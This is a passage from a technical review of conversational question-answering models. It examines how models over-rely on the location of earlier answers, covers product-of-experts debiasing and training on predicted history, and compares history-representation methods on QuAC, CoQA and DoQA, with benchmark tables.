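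Two changes to the training passages suggest how the damage arises. When Ko and colleagues cut each passage down to its first sentence, BERT's score on normal passages rose from 37.5 to 81.2. When they kept the whole passage but shuffled its sentences, it rose to 81.9. The questions and answers were the same in all three cases, so they were enough to teach BERT to read. The damage seems to come from the later sentences, which never contained the answer in the original order. Every training step therefore lowered the scores BERT gave them, regardless of their content.

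The effect was weaker when position was a less exact cue. BERT scored 43.1 when trained only on answers in the second sentence and 66.7 when trained on answers in the fifth sentence or later. Later sentences begin at word positions that vary more from passage to passage. The location of the next answer in QuAC is even less predictable, which is one reason to expect a weaker dependence on position there than in Ko and colleagues' most extreme case.

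Shinoda and colleagues studied a cue closer to an answer marker, the distance between the answer and the nearest word that the text shares with the question. If the answer runs from word s to word e, the position of a shared word j relative to it is

f(j) = j − s if j comes before the answer

f(j) = 0 if j is inside the answer

f(j) = j − e if j comes after the answer

The relative position d is the value of f(j) closest to zero among the shared words. One of their examples asks how often the magazine Juggler is published, and the text says that it "is released twice a year". The answer is "twice", and the shared word "is" comes two words before it, so d = −2. The equivalent measure for a conversation uses marked words instead of shared words, and an answer that starts right after the previous one has d = −1.

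The earlier comparison, in which a model trained with the shared word before the answer did badly when the word came after it, was one of several. BERT trained only on answers that contain a shared word (d = 0) scored 82.9 on test questions of the same kind, while BERT trained on all the data scored 86.5. When the nearest shared word came three or more words after the answer, the first model scored 52.9 and the second 81.4. Like Ko and colleagues' models, the models trained on restricted data did well when answers were in the same positions as in training and much worse when they were elsewhere.

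### Training a model alongside a bias-only model

Collecting new data is one remedy, but it is expensive, and any new collection will have patterns of its own. Several groups proposed a way to use the existing data in 2019, among them Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first train a bias-only model, which sees the suspect cue and nothing else. They then train the main model in combination with it, and use the main model alone at test time. If p_i is the main model's probability for candidate i and b_i is the bias-only model's, training uses the product

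p̂_i = p_i b_i / Σ_j p_j b_j

which is the same as softmax(log p + log b). The bias-only model stays fixed, and training adjusts the main model so that p̂, not p, is high for the correct answer.

Using the product changes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step. In ordinary training, a step changes the score of candidate i in proportion to y_i − p_i, where y_i is 1 for the correct candidate and 0 for the others. With the product, the change is proportional to y_i − p̂_i.

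In the example of the invented violinist, the odds based on location were 8 to 1 in favour of the nearer of two candidates. Suppose that the nearer candidate is correct in 8 of 9 such training questions, and that an untrained main model gives each candidate a probability of 1/2. The table shows how strongly training pushes on the nearer candidate's score.

| Correct candidate | Share of questions | Push in ordinary training | Push with the bias-only model |
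|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 8/9 | +1/2 | +1/9 |
| Further away | 1/9 | −1/2 | −8/9 |
| Average | | +0.39 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the gradients consistently move the main model towards choosing text near earlier answers. When its predictions are multiplied by those of the bias-only model, these gradients cancel out, because the product already favours the nearer candidate by the right amount. Anything in the question that distinguishes the two candidates still produces a gradient, so training encourages the main model to use that information instead of distance.

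According to *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019), if the bias-only model is certain of the correct answer, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from that example. If the bias-only model gives every candidate the same probability, the main model trains as usual.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule, assuming that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the answer is known. In the terms used earlier for conversations, the bias-only model supplies the prior and the main model learns the likelihood.

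That assumption often fails, and the main model may then overcorrect. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding two tokens to natural language inference examples. The first usually indicated the correct label, and the second showed when the first was random. In those random cases, the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected error from its own scores. It still did this when used alone at test time, and gave the label suggested by the first token a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

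Their solution is to let the main model decide how far to trust the cue on each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The weight g(x) is positive, and the model computes it from the input x. Using this learned weight raised the figure from 22.5% to 34.5%. On some other datasets the weight drifted towards zero, which switches off the bias-only model, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty to keep that model in use. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, which may inflate the results that depend on it.

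### Recovering from one-sentence training

Ko and colleagues applied both versions to BERT trained on examples whose answers were in the first sentence. Their bias-only model was a table of how often the training answers appeared in each sentence position. The baseline in the second row replaces the words' position numbers with random ones, while keeping the words in the same order.

| Training method | F1, answer in first sentence | F1, answer elsewhere | F1, all questions |
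|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Random positions | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
| Product | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Product with learned weight | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

With the learned weight, BERT's score rose from 37.48 to 81.64, even though every training answer was in the first sentence. Training on a random sample of the same size gave a score only 3.4 points higher.

The plain product did much worse, probably because Ko and colleagues used the frequency itself as log b, which gave words in the first sentence 1 and all other words 0. This multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only e^1, or 2.7, although every training answer was in that sentence, so the main model had to learn the rest of the preference itself. The learned weight averaged 7.42 during training, which raises the factor to about 1,700. Words outside the first sentence then have almost no probability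 in the product, so training hardly changes their scores. This has much the same effect as cutting the passage down to its first sentence, and the two methods' final scores are almost equal.

Shinoda and colleagues built a bias-only model that needs no table. It is a BERT model whose only input is which words of the text also appear in the question, so it can learn whatever rule about distance the data supports. They used it, with a learned weight, on the training set in which the shared word always came before the answer. On test questions where the shared word came immediately after the answer, the main model's score rose from 71.6 to 82.7. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) doesn't specify the cue. It trains a weak model on the full task, assuming that this model will pick up the biases, and combines it with the main model in the same way. Researchers were still using the product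 in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

### A bias-only model for conversations

Choi and colleagues' transition matrix could play the same role for QuAC, since it predicts the next answer's chunk without using the question. A span selector needs a probability for each word, so the simplest choice is to divide T(i, j), the matrix's probability of moving from chunk i to chunk j, evenly among the n_j words of chunk j:

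b(w) = T(i, j) / n_j for every word w in chunk j

In the invented matrix, T(4, 5) was 0.24 and T(4, 9) was 0.03. With 33 words per chunk, each word in chunk 5 gets 0.0073 and each word in chunk 9 gets 0.0009, so the odds stay 8 to 1. The special token for "no answer" gets the matrix's probability for that outcome. The first question of a conversation has no previous answer, so it needs a separate table of where first answers lie. Clark and colleagues use separate bias-only models for the first and last words of an answer. Here, a second matrix built from last words would serve as the last-word model.

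Ko and colleagues' experience suggests using the logarithms of these probabilities instead of the raw values. They also tried a table of how often answers started at each word position, but it raised BERT's score only from 37.5 to at most 38.6. They attribute the small gain to the table's soft distribution. But a frequency of 0.01 used directly as log b multiplies a word's odds by only 1.01, so the table could hardly have had any effect.

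A learned weight also seems necessary, because the wording of a question often shows whether location is a good guide. "What happened next?" probably has its answer nearby, while "Where was she born?" may not. With the plain product, a model could learn to subtract the preference for nearby text whenever it saw the second kind of question, and then avoid nearby text when used alone. Shinoda and colleagues found that the plain product with a handmade prior lowered the score when shared words came immediately after the answer from 71.6 to 25.2, while the same prior with a learned weight left the score almost unchanged.

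The 12 chunks are also too coarse. Each has room for two average answers, so the matrix can't represent rules such as "start just after the marked words" or "avoid the marked words", and the main model would still gain from learning them. A small network whose only input is the answer markers, one bit per passage word, would be closer to Shinoda and colleagues' approach. It could learn to favor words near the marked ones and to rule out the marked words themselves, so the main model would gain less from learning either.

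A designer could avoid the problem by leaving out the markers, but the main model would then lose whatever they contribute to understanding the question. Training FlowQA with a bias-only model would be worthwhile if the resulting model outperformed the version without markers, which scored 59.3 on normal QuAC passages and 56.9 under the repeat attack.

No published study appears to have tried a previous-answer transition matrix as the bias-only model. The nearest test, which uses another method, is in *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024). They trained FlanT5-large, a model that generates its answers as text, on 500 questions from each of two datasets derived from QuAC and CoQA. Every answer was in the same sentence as the previous answer or in the next sentence. To weaken the effect of this selection, they had the original model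 answer the training questions, discarded answers too different from the reference, and used the rest as extra training targets with a weight of 10 or 20%. The idea is that the original model has less of a preference for nearby text.

The table gives the results in ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, scored from 0 to 100. "Near" questions have answers in the positions used for training, and "far" questions have answers elsewhere.

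| Training | QuAC data, near | QuAC data, far | CoQA data, near | CoQA data, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 34.0 | 17.3 | 47.4 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary | 67.5 | 20.8 | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| With the original model's answers | 65.7 | 21.9 | 66.3 | 53.7 |

Ordinary training raised the score on QuAC by 33.5 points for near questions and 3.5 for far ones. On CoQA, the gains were 17.2 and 12.1, so what the model learned from near questions carried over to far ones much better. This agrees with the contrast Chiang and colleagues found in a different kind of model. The remedy had little effect on QuAC, raising the score by 1.1 points on far questions and lowering it by 1.8 on near ones.

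One of Liu and colleagues' examples also shows that success can be hard to measure. After an answer about the Blue Jays' record in the World Series, the student asks what else their manager, Cito Gaston, did. The ordinarily trained model used the next sentence and replied that Gaston was the first African-American manager to win a World Series. The model trained with the remedy gave the reference answer, from the first sentence, that Gaston had worked with players individually. Both replies answer the question, but only the reference answer is marked correct, so some apparent errors on far questions may be reasonable answers that the teacher didn't choose.

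### The cost when location is a valid cue

Training against a cue usually lowers the score wherever the cue still works. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with a simpler version of the added token, the product raised accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3% when the token was random at test time, but lowered it from 86.5% to 81.3% when the token remained informative. They also tested BiDAF on SQuAD passages with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Their best version raised F1 from 42.5 to 51.8 on these passages and lowered it from 80.6 to 75.9 on ordinary ones.

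Reducing a model's dependence on answer position lowers its score less where position is a weak cue. Ko and colleagues' method with a learned weight changed BERT's score by only 0.2 points when they trained it on all of SQuAD, where answers occur throughout the passage. The cue helps more on QuAC, where training FlowQA without the location signal lowers its score by 5.1 points.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, give two reasons for the loss in performance. The method is designed for data on which the cue no longer works, so it isn't optimized for data like the training data. It also reduces the amount of useful training data, because the model learns little from examples it can solve with the cue alone. For QuAC, this would mean learning less from questions with nearby answers, many of which are follow-ups that also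 require an understanding of the conversation.

He and colleagues call a cue's relation to the answer a bias if that relation changes between training and use. By this definition, the last answer's location is a bias only if eventual users move through a text differently from QuAC's students. In the violinist example, a model that had unlearned location would choose the distant candidate. That choice is right about a quarter of the time if users behave like QuAC's students and three quarters of the time if they are equally likely to ask about either place.

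A designer could avoid this choice by keeping the main model and the transition matrix separate. Multiplying the model's probabilities by the matrix at test time would restore the preference for nearby text where that preference is valid. Elsewhere, the designer could use a matrix estimated from the new users' conversations, which would require some conversations with the answers marked. Both uses would work only as well as the independence assumption holds. Training on the model's own earlier answers can also weaken the dependence, since it makes the markers less reliable from the start.

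Training can weaken a shortcut without hurting performance where the shortcut helps. The passage retrievers in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search* rely too heavily on the conversation so far. A retriever trained without the current question still placed the right passage in its top ten 78% as often as the normal one. The researchers blamed the training, which compared the right passage with random ones that were too easy to reject. They added hard negatives, which are wrong passages that an earlier version of the retriever had ranked highly. The success rate rose from 50% to 63% after a change of topic, and from 81% to 88% when the topic stayed the same. Hiding parts of the history during training was less effective.

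A span selector already compares the right answer with every other word in the passage, so this remedy doesn't transfer directly. The nearest equivalent would be to add plausible wrong answers near the previous answer, such as the unmarked copies in the repeat attack. A model trained on those copies might just learn to reject duplicated sentences, so a fair test would need a different kind of distractor.

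## What happens when models must rely on their own earlier answers

Nearly all the QuAC and CoQA scores so far come from tests with gold history, in which a model's own mistakes never affect its markers. A deployed system has gold history only if a person corrects each answer before the next question. Siblini and colleagues suggest that this could happen in customer support, where a model proposes answers to a human agent. If a chatbot working alone has learned to look near earlier correct answers, a mistake on one question should make it more likely to get the next one wrong.

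### How one wrong answer misplaces the next marker

To measure this, Siblini and colleagues run each recorded conversation in order. The model answers the first question with no words marked in the passage. A program then marks the words of that answer, and the model receives the second question with those markers in place. If the model wrongly replies "no answer", the program marks nothing for that turn. The ordinary test differs only in marking the human answers.

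Suppose the student asks the biographer where the invented violinist toured. The correct answer is in chunk 4, but the model returns a sentence about her recordings in chunk 9. The student's next recorded question is "Did the critics like it?" The answer is in chunk 5, which is now four chunks from the marker instead of one. With the earlier illustrative penalty of 0.5 per chunk, the answer's score falls by 1.5, which cuts its odds by a factor of about 4.5.

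A model that avoids text from earlier answers will now avoid the sentence about the recordings, which will be the right answer if the student asks about them later. A model that reads the earlier answer carefully also goes wrong, because it takes "it" to mean the recordings. All three views of how models use earlier answers therefore predict lower accuracy.

The mistake also remains in the input for several turns, because the HAE models mark up to six earlier answers. If a model got 54% of its answers right and its errors were independent, all six markers would be correct only about 2% of the time. This estimate exaggerates the damage because real errors are often partial, but a fully correct set of markers must still be rare late in a conversation.

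### The markers' advantage disappears on QuAC

Siblini and colleagues first tested models that had trained on gold history in the usual way.

| Model | F1, gold history | F1, predicted history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without history | 54.4 | 54.4 | 0 |
| BERT with HAE | 63.4 | 53.5 | 9.9 |
| BERT with PosHAE | 64.4 | 54.2 | 10.2 |

The markers raise scores by nine or ten points with gold history but don't help with predicted history. There, both models score below plain BERT by less than a point, which could easily be chance.

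Since the markers are still right some of the time, they must do harm when they are wrong. We can roughly estimate that harm by treating F1 as the share of questions answered correctly and assuming that only the last answer matters. Under these assumptions, BERT with HAE has a correct marker 53.5% of the time and scores 63.4 on those questions. To average 53.5 overall, it must score about 42 on the rest, some 12 points below a model with no history. Part of that gap probably comes from harder questions, because a model that has just made a mistake is more likely to be in a hard conversation.

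### Compounding errors on CoQA

Models without markers also lose points when they depend on their own earlier answers. In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) tested SDNet on CoQA, giving it the last two questions and answers as text. Its F1 fell from 76.0 with gold history to 71.6 with predicted history, with a loss of between three and five points on each of the five kinds of passage. The score with predicted history is still above the 69.4 that Zhu and colleagues reported for SDNet without history, so on CoQA a model's own answers seem to be better than no history.

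Mandya and colleagues give an example in which an error carries over from one question to the next. In a story about a girl and her dog in the woods, the girl is "a little scared" and thinks of turning back, while the dog is "acting very interested" in something in the bushes. When asked "How about the dog?", SDNet answered "little". The next question was "How did he feel?" With gold history, SDNet answered correctly that the dog was acting very interested. With its own answer in the history, it replied "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl.

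The second error begins just three words after "little" in the passage, as one would expect from a model that looks near its last answer. But the error could be explained more simply by the loss of the gold history. The gold answer to the first question, "acting very interested", also answers the second, so removing it would hurt SDNet whether or not the model used location.

If errors compound, models should lose more points in long conversations than in short ones. In experiments on children's stories, Mandya and colleagues found a loss of 5.7 points in conversations of fewer than 12 turns and 6.8 points in longer ones. Because this difference is small, most of the harm may come from errors in the last answer or two rather than from a steady buildup.

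### Conversations between people and models

Recorded questions stay the same even when a model answers wrongly, so Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, had people talk to four models about 100 QuAC passages. As in QuAC, the questioners couldn't see the passage. They asked 8 to 12 questions, then read the passage and judged the answers. Two more people checked each judgement, and the majority decided. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions and answers. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* later reused these conversations to test models on noisy history.

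The simplest of the four models is a BERT that receives the last two questions and answers as text, so even this model uses the conversation history. GraphFlow marks earlier turns and uses a graph network to connect the question, the history and the passage. HAM combines PosHAE markers with learned weights on each turn. ExCorD trains on both the original questions and rewritten versions that make sense by themselves. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that people judged correct.

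| Model | F1, gold history | F1, predicted history | Loss | Correct, all questions (%) | Correct, answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with two turns | 63.2 | 54.6 | 8.6 | 82.6 | 75.9 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 15.3 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 8.2 | 87.8 | 84.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 6.5 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

GraphFlow scores higher than BERT when the benchmark supplies the gold answers to earlier questions. But it scores lowest of the models compared when they must rely on their own earlier answers, and human judges also found it the least accurate. ExCorD leads HAM by 2.3 points with gold answers, though the judges rated the two almost equally.

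About 6 of the 15.3 points GraphFlow lost came from recognising fewer unanswerable questions. It recognised 59.3% of them with gold history but only 33.0% with predicted history, and they make up about 22.7% of the questions scored. Li and colleagues note that GraphFlow uses a separate network to decide whether a question has an answer, which they consider harder to calibrate.

The human percentages are much higher than the F1 scores, partly because a judge can accept any correct answer, while F1 compares each answer with a few references. The questions also differed. About a third of those asked of BERT, HAM and ExCorD had no answer, compared with a fifth in QuAC, and people asked more open questions, such as "What else is interesting?". Li and colleagues think this happened because the models' mistakes made follow-up questions harder to ask, and because the models, unlike QuAC's teachers,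 couldn't signal which answers were worth pursuing.

On answerable questions, all three models that represent the history explicitly beat BERT by 7 to 9 percentage points. Two of the three, GraphFlow and HAM, use markers, so this is evidence that markers can be useful even when a benchmark doesn't supply correct earlier answers.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the fourth question in a conversation about Vortex I, a rock festival in Oregon, was "Who played at the festival?" BERT predicted that the question had no answer, while the other three models listed the bands. The festival had come up in the first answer, which was no longer in BERT's input because that input covers only two earlier turns. BERT's disadvantage may therefore come from having less history as well as from how it represents that history.

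False "no answer" replies like this one explain most of BERT's deficit. The rates that Li and colleagues report imply that BERT wrongly gave that reply to about 15% of answerable questions, while HAM and ExCorD did so for 7 or 8%. The three models returned wrong text about equally often. BERT seems to have been more likely than the other two to reply "no answer" when it failed to resolve what a question referred to.

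### Questions that stop making sense

The fall under predicted history can also come from the test itself, because the recorded questions were replies to different answers. Li and colleagues read 100 QuAC conversations in which ExCorD had supplied its own history and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. They sorted these into three types:

- In 44.0% of the cases, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything in the conversation. One student asked for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb and should have been told "Punch in the Face". ExCorD replied "no answer", and the next question was "How did it fare?"
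- In 39.1%, the question didn't fit the conversation, though a reader of the passage might still answer it. One asked whether the preacher Billy Graham retired after his mumps diagnosis, when ExCorD had not mentioned mumps.
- In 16.9%, the right answer changed. A student asked what followed "this change in crew" in the band Testament, but ExCorD had described a different change from the one in the human answer.

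Even a correct answer can invalidate the next question. In the first group, 37.0% of cases arose because ExCorD gave a different but valid answer to an open question. Even a model with perfect reading comprehension could not avoid all such cases.

Invalid questions could explain the whole fall in ExCorD's score, but only if wrong history did no harm to the other 77% of questions. ExCorD lost 6.5 points over all questions, so the invalid 23% would have to lose an average of about 28 points each.

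Li and colleagues tried to repair the broken references. They ran a program that works out what pronouns refer to, once with the gold history and once with the predicted history. If a pronoun's referent differed between the two, they replaced the pronoun with the name from the gold history, so that "How did it fare?" would become a question about the song. In a manual check, the program found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid.

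These repairs barely changed the scores. ExCorD rose from 61.2 to 61.9 and HAM from 57.2 to 57.3, while BERT fell by 0.1 and GraphFlow by 1.4. Replacing the flagged questions with stand-alone versions written by people had no larger effect. Broken references therefore seem to explain little of the fall, although the repairs missed some and left the other two types of invalid question largely untouched. Evaluation with the rewritten questions agreed better with human judgements for most pairs of models, but it still picked the same winner as the judges on fewer than 70% of passages.

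Scoring can also penalise a model for giving good answers in a different order from the reference answers. Suppose a passage contains two interesting facts, and the student asks for one and then for another. If the model gives them in reverse order, the student still learns both, but the model can score close to zero on each question. Rewriting pronouns doesn't fix this problem, which should matter most on QuAC, where open questions are common.

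### Location, content and the change of history

When a model answers wrongly, the marker moves, the marked words mean something different, and the next question may no longer fit. The drop in performance from gold to predicted history combines all of these effects. The repeat attack at least kept the questions and the marked words the same.

Siblini and colleagues' figures still agree well with the earlier experiments on BERT with markers. In Chiang and colleagues' tests, the model scored 54.9 without its location signal and 55.3 under the repeat attack. In Siblini and colleagues' tests, it scored 53.5 when its own earlier answers were marked. All three scores are close to that of BERT without history, as one would expect if most of the gain from markers on QuAC depends on their being the usual distance from the next answer.

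Li and colleagues' results fit that explanation less well. HAM with PosHAE markers lost 8.2 points, while BERT with plain text lost 8.6. If trust in the marker's position were the main cause, HAM should have lost more. However, BERT might find its earlier answers by matching their words, in which case the comparison can't separate the effects of location and content in either model.

Sorting errors by their distance from the correct answer would help test whether location matters more than content. When a model chooses the wrong sentence from the right chunk, its marker is close to the right position but on the wrong content. If location matters more, these errors should do little harm to the next answer, while errors at the far end of the section should do a lot. The published results average over both kinds of error.

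### Training on the model's own answers

One remedy is to train the model on its own earlier answers, including the wrong ones. Siblini and colleagues had the model answer each training question and learn from the correct answer, then move on to the next question with either its own answer or the human one marked. They tried three ways of choosing which answer to mark: always using the model's, choosing at random with equal odds, and gradually raising the share of the model's answers from 0 to 100%. The gradual schedule follows an older method called scheduled sampling, which avoids training on the nearly random answers a model gives early in training.

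| Markers in training | HAE, gold history | HAE, predicted history | PosHAE, gold history | PosHAE, predicted history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 63.4 | 53.5 | 64.4 | 54.2 |
| Model's answers only | 59.5 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| Coin flip | 61.6 | 55.9 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| Gradual change | 60.7 | 56.7 | 62.4 | 58.1 |

The gradual schedule works best. It raises PosHAE's score from 54.2 to 58.1 with predicted history and lowers it from 64.4 to 62.4 with gold history. The gap between the two tests shrinks from 10.2 points to 4.3, so the model has become less dependent on correct markers. It still uses them, since it scores eight points above plain BERT when they are correct.

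However, a simpler model does just as well without any markers. Siblini and colleagues gave BERT the text of the earlier questions but no information about the earlier answers. It scored 58.3 with either kind of history, because the user's questions are always available to a system. Chiang and colleagues' BERT without a location signal, which receives much the same input, scored 58.0. Even with the best of the three remedies, a model given its own earlier answers does no better than one given only the questions.

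Qu and colleagues' conclusion that earlier questions contribute little may therefore hold only for gold history. A correct answer reveals most of what its question was about, so the question adds little. When the answers are unreliable, however, including the questions adds about four points. Siblini and colleagues guess that combining questions and answers would work best, but they didn't test this.

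Mandya and colleagues had tried similar training on CoQA. On children's stories, SDNet scored 61.6 with human answers in its history and 54.1 with predicted ones. The best result from mixing the two in training was 59.1, achieved by training fully on human answers first and then choosing between human and predicted ones with equal probability. Starting to mix in predictions after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) gave only 54.8.

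The coin flip helped less on the other four kinds of passage, with gains of 0.8 to 2.1 points. It's hard to draw conclusions about the gradual schedule because the text describes moving from human answers to predicted ones, but the printed formula makes human answers more likely over time.

### Leaving out doubtful answers

The gradual schedule did not help in a later test that supplied earlier turns as text, without markers. That test, in *Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2023), compared several ways of training BERT on QuAC.

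| Earlier answers given to BERT | F1 on QuAC |
|---|---|
| None, only the earlier questions | 55.4 |
| All of the model's own | 55.8 |
| All of the model's own, after the gradual schedule | 54.2 |
| Only those the model was fairly certain of | 57.4 |
| Gold | 59.9 |

Adding gold answers to the earlier questions raised the score by 4.4 points, but adding the model's own answers raised it by only 0.3. The gradual schedule scored worse than leaving the answers out. This suggests that unreliable answers help little even in a model without markers, and that location alone therefore doesn't explain why predicted history fails on QuAC.

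Jeong and colleagues' own remedy is to drop the answers that are probably wrong. They run the model several times on the same question, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and average the resulting probabilities p(k) over the K possible positions in the passage. The uncertainty is the normalised entropy,

s = −(1 / log K) Σ_k p(k) log p(k)

which is 0 when all the probability falls on one position and 1 when it is spread evenly. Answers above a threshold don't enter the history. In one conversation about the Japanese film studio Ghibli, BERT wrongly attributed a film's success to a composer's "big break". When that answer stayed in the history, BERT also got the next question wrong, about the studio's other output. When the filter removed it, BERT correctly named two later films.

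The filter can also remove a correct answer. In a conversation about the pop group Girls Aloud, the student asked what else they had done, and BERT correctly answered that they had written an autobiography. The filter dropped this answer as too uncertain. When the student asked "What else did they do?" again, BERT repeated it, while the version that had kept the answer gave a new one, about a deal with a hair care brand. The earlier answer helped here by indicating which text the model had already used, which is consistent with the view that models rule out such text.

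A model's own earlier answers are more useful when the system must also find the passage. In that setting, *Open-Domain Conversational Question Answering with Historical Answers* (2022) reports better results with these answers than without them, although a weaker answering model made the search for passages worse. An earlier answer can supply names and other search terms, which a system given a single passage doesn't need.

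In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real chatbot conversations and found that recent language models could also carry errors from their earlier responses into later ones. They also found that replacing the earlier responses with one-sentence summaries often did not make new responses worse.

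## Whether the dependence harms performance on new subjects and with little training data

Nearly all the models so far were trained on a large collection of conversations and tested on more questions of the same kind. Someone building a system to answer cooking or travel questions rarely has that much data, and will often train a model on one collection and use it on another. This creates a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. A model trained on QuAC may have learned how far apart answers usually are in that dataset, and the pattern may not hold in the new conversations.

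Gekhman, Oved and colleagues tested this in *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering*. Earlier comparisons had often used different language models for different methods of supplying the conversation history, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the method. For example, a large Longformer without the conversation history scored 65.6 F1 on QuAC, more than BERT had scored with HAE markers. The researchers therefore rebuilt several methods on the same model, a Longformer already trained on SQuAD 2.0.

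They compared six methods. Concatenation adds the earlier questions and answers to the input as text. Rewriting uses a second model to turn the current question into one that makes sense on its own. A third method combines concatenation and rewriting. ExCorD uses rewritten questions only during training. HAE marks earlier answers in the passage, and PosHAE also numbers them by turn.

There were five settings:

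- the standard test, with training and testing on QuAC;
- the same test with a large Longformer that had first trained on CoQA;
- training on only 1, 5, 10 or 20% of QuAC, where 1% is about 800 questions;
- testing the standard models on eight unseen domains, five from CoQA and three from a collection of forum conversations called DoQA;
- testing them on conversations in which some of the earlier answers are wrong.

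### Gains over a model without history

F1 scores from different datasets are hard to compare, because some datasets are harder than others. Gekhman and colleagues therefore report each method's percentage gain over a no-history baseline in the same setting:

gain = 100 × (F1 with history − F1 without history) / F1 without history

On the standard test, PosHAE scored 69.8 and the baseline 60.4, a gain of 9.4 points, or 15.6% of the baseline score. The same gain in points is a larger percentage when the baseline is lower, so small differences in percentage gain between settings mean little.

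The table gives the gains in percent. The small-data column shows the average gain across the four reduced training sets. MarCQAp, in the last row, is the researchers' own method, explained below.

| Method | QuAC, all data | QuAC, 1% of data | QuAC, small-data average | Unseen domains, average | Some wrong history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | +8.9 | −2.4 | +1.3 | +11.4 | +10.8 |
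| Rewriting | +7.0 | +3.3 | +6.2 | +3.6 | +12.2 |
| Rewriting and concatenation | +11.4 | −6.0 | +5.1 | +10.0 | +17.2 |
| ExCorD | +11.8 | +2.2 | +6.3 | +14.1 | +13.8 |
| HAE | +14.2 | −1.1 | +3.1 | +7.2 | +16.0 |
| PosHAE | +15.6 | −10.0 | +1.5 | +4.6 | +20.4 |
| MarCQAp | +16.2 | +7.1 | +13.6 | +19.6 | +24.9 |

Of the six methods, PosHAE performs best on QuAC but second worst on the unseen domains, where plain concatenation gains more than twice as much. With 1% of the training data, PosHAE scores 40.5, below the 45.0 of a model without access to the conversation history.

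A positional shortcut could explain part of these results. The method that describes the locations of earlier answers most precisely does best where those locations follow the familiar pattern, and it loses most of its advantage elsewhere. But a shortcut doesn't explain the loss with 1% of the training data, because the test questions still come from QuAC and the answers are just as close together.

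### Do the marker embeddings overfit?

Gekhman and colleagues blame the marker embeddings, the learned vectors that tell the model which words belong to earlier answers. These vectors aren't part of the language model's pretraining, so it must learn them from the QuAC conversations alone. It learns them badly when it has few conversations and may overfit them to QuAC when it has many. PosHAE has more to learn than HAE because it uses a separate vector for each turn. Its gain is −10.0% with 1% of the data, +2.0% with 5%, +4.2% with 10% and +9.9% with 20%.

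The small-data result may arise because the extra vectors start out meaningless. PosHAE adds one of them to every word of the passage, and 800 questions may be too few to stop them from disrupting what the model had already learned. Overfitting seems less likely, because the vectors hold only roughly ten thousand numbers in a model with more than a hundred million.

A model can learn to use marker embeddings from a few thousand questions, at least in some conditions. For *DoQA*, Campos, Otegi and colleagues (2020) collected 2,437 conversations about cooking, travel and films, based on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. One worker asked questions about a post, and another answered by selecting text from a long reply to it. When they trained BERT on about 4,600 cooking questions, HAE markers raised its score on new cooking conversations from 40.1 to 47.8. In the Longformer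 study, HAE raised the score by only 0.8 points with about 4,000 QuAC training questions.

Campos and colleagues also trained BERT on QuAC alone and tested it on DoQA, as the later study did with Longformer. Their results seem to disagree, since markers improved BERT's scores by six to nine points on all three subjects but barely improved Longformer's.

| Model trained on QuAC | Cooking | Travel | Films |
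|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without history | 40.2 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| BERT with HAE | 46.2 | 42.7 | 45.4 |
| Longformer without history | 46.9 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| Longformer with HAE | 45.0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Longformer with concatenated history | 54.8 | 48.4 | 52.0 |

The average scores with markers are nearly the same in both studies, at 44.8 for BERT and 45.1 for Longformer. The studies disagree on the baseline, which is the score without history. Switching to Longformer raised the average baseline by eight points and the average with markers by 0.3. On QuAC itself, the same switch raised both by about six points. Longformer can also score above 45, since it scored up to ten points more when it received the history as text.

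Longformer's better reading, which probably came partly from SQuAD, therefore carried over to the forum posts when it was trained without markers, but apparently not when it was trained with them. That would fit Lewis and Fan's account, in which a model learns less from the question when it has a helpful clue, but it would also fit badly learned embeddings that interfere with reading unfamiliar text. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, because the two implementations were separate.

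### Putting the markers in the text

To test their explanation, Gekhman and colleagues built MarCQAp, which marks earlier answers without new embeddings. It inserts a number in angle brackets as text at the start and end of each earlier answer. For question k, answer j gets the number k − 1 − j, so the latest answer gets 0 and the one before it gets 1. It also adds the words "NO ANSWER" to the end of the passage and marks them for any earlier question that had no answer.

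Suppose the invented violinist's biography has three sentences. The student has asked where she toured and whether the critics liked her, and now asks, "Did she win anything?" For this third question, the model receives the question and the following passage:

⟨1⟩ She toured Italy with her brother. ⟨1⟩ ⟨0⟩ Critics in Rome admired her playing. ⟨0⟩ Her recordings later won several prizes. NO ANSWER

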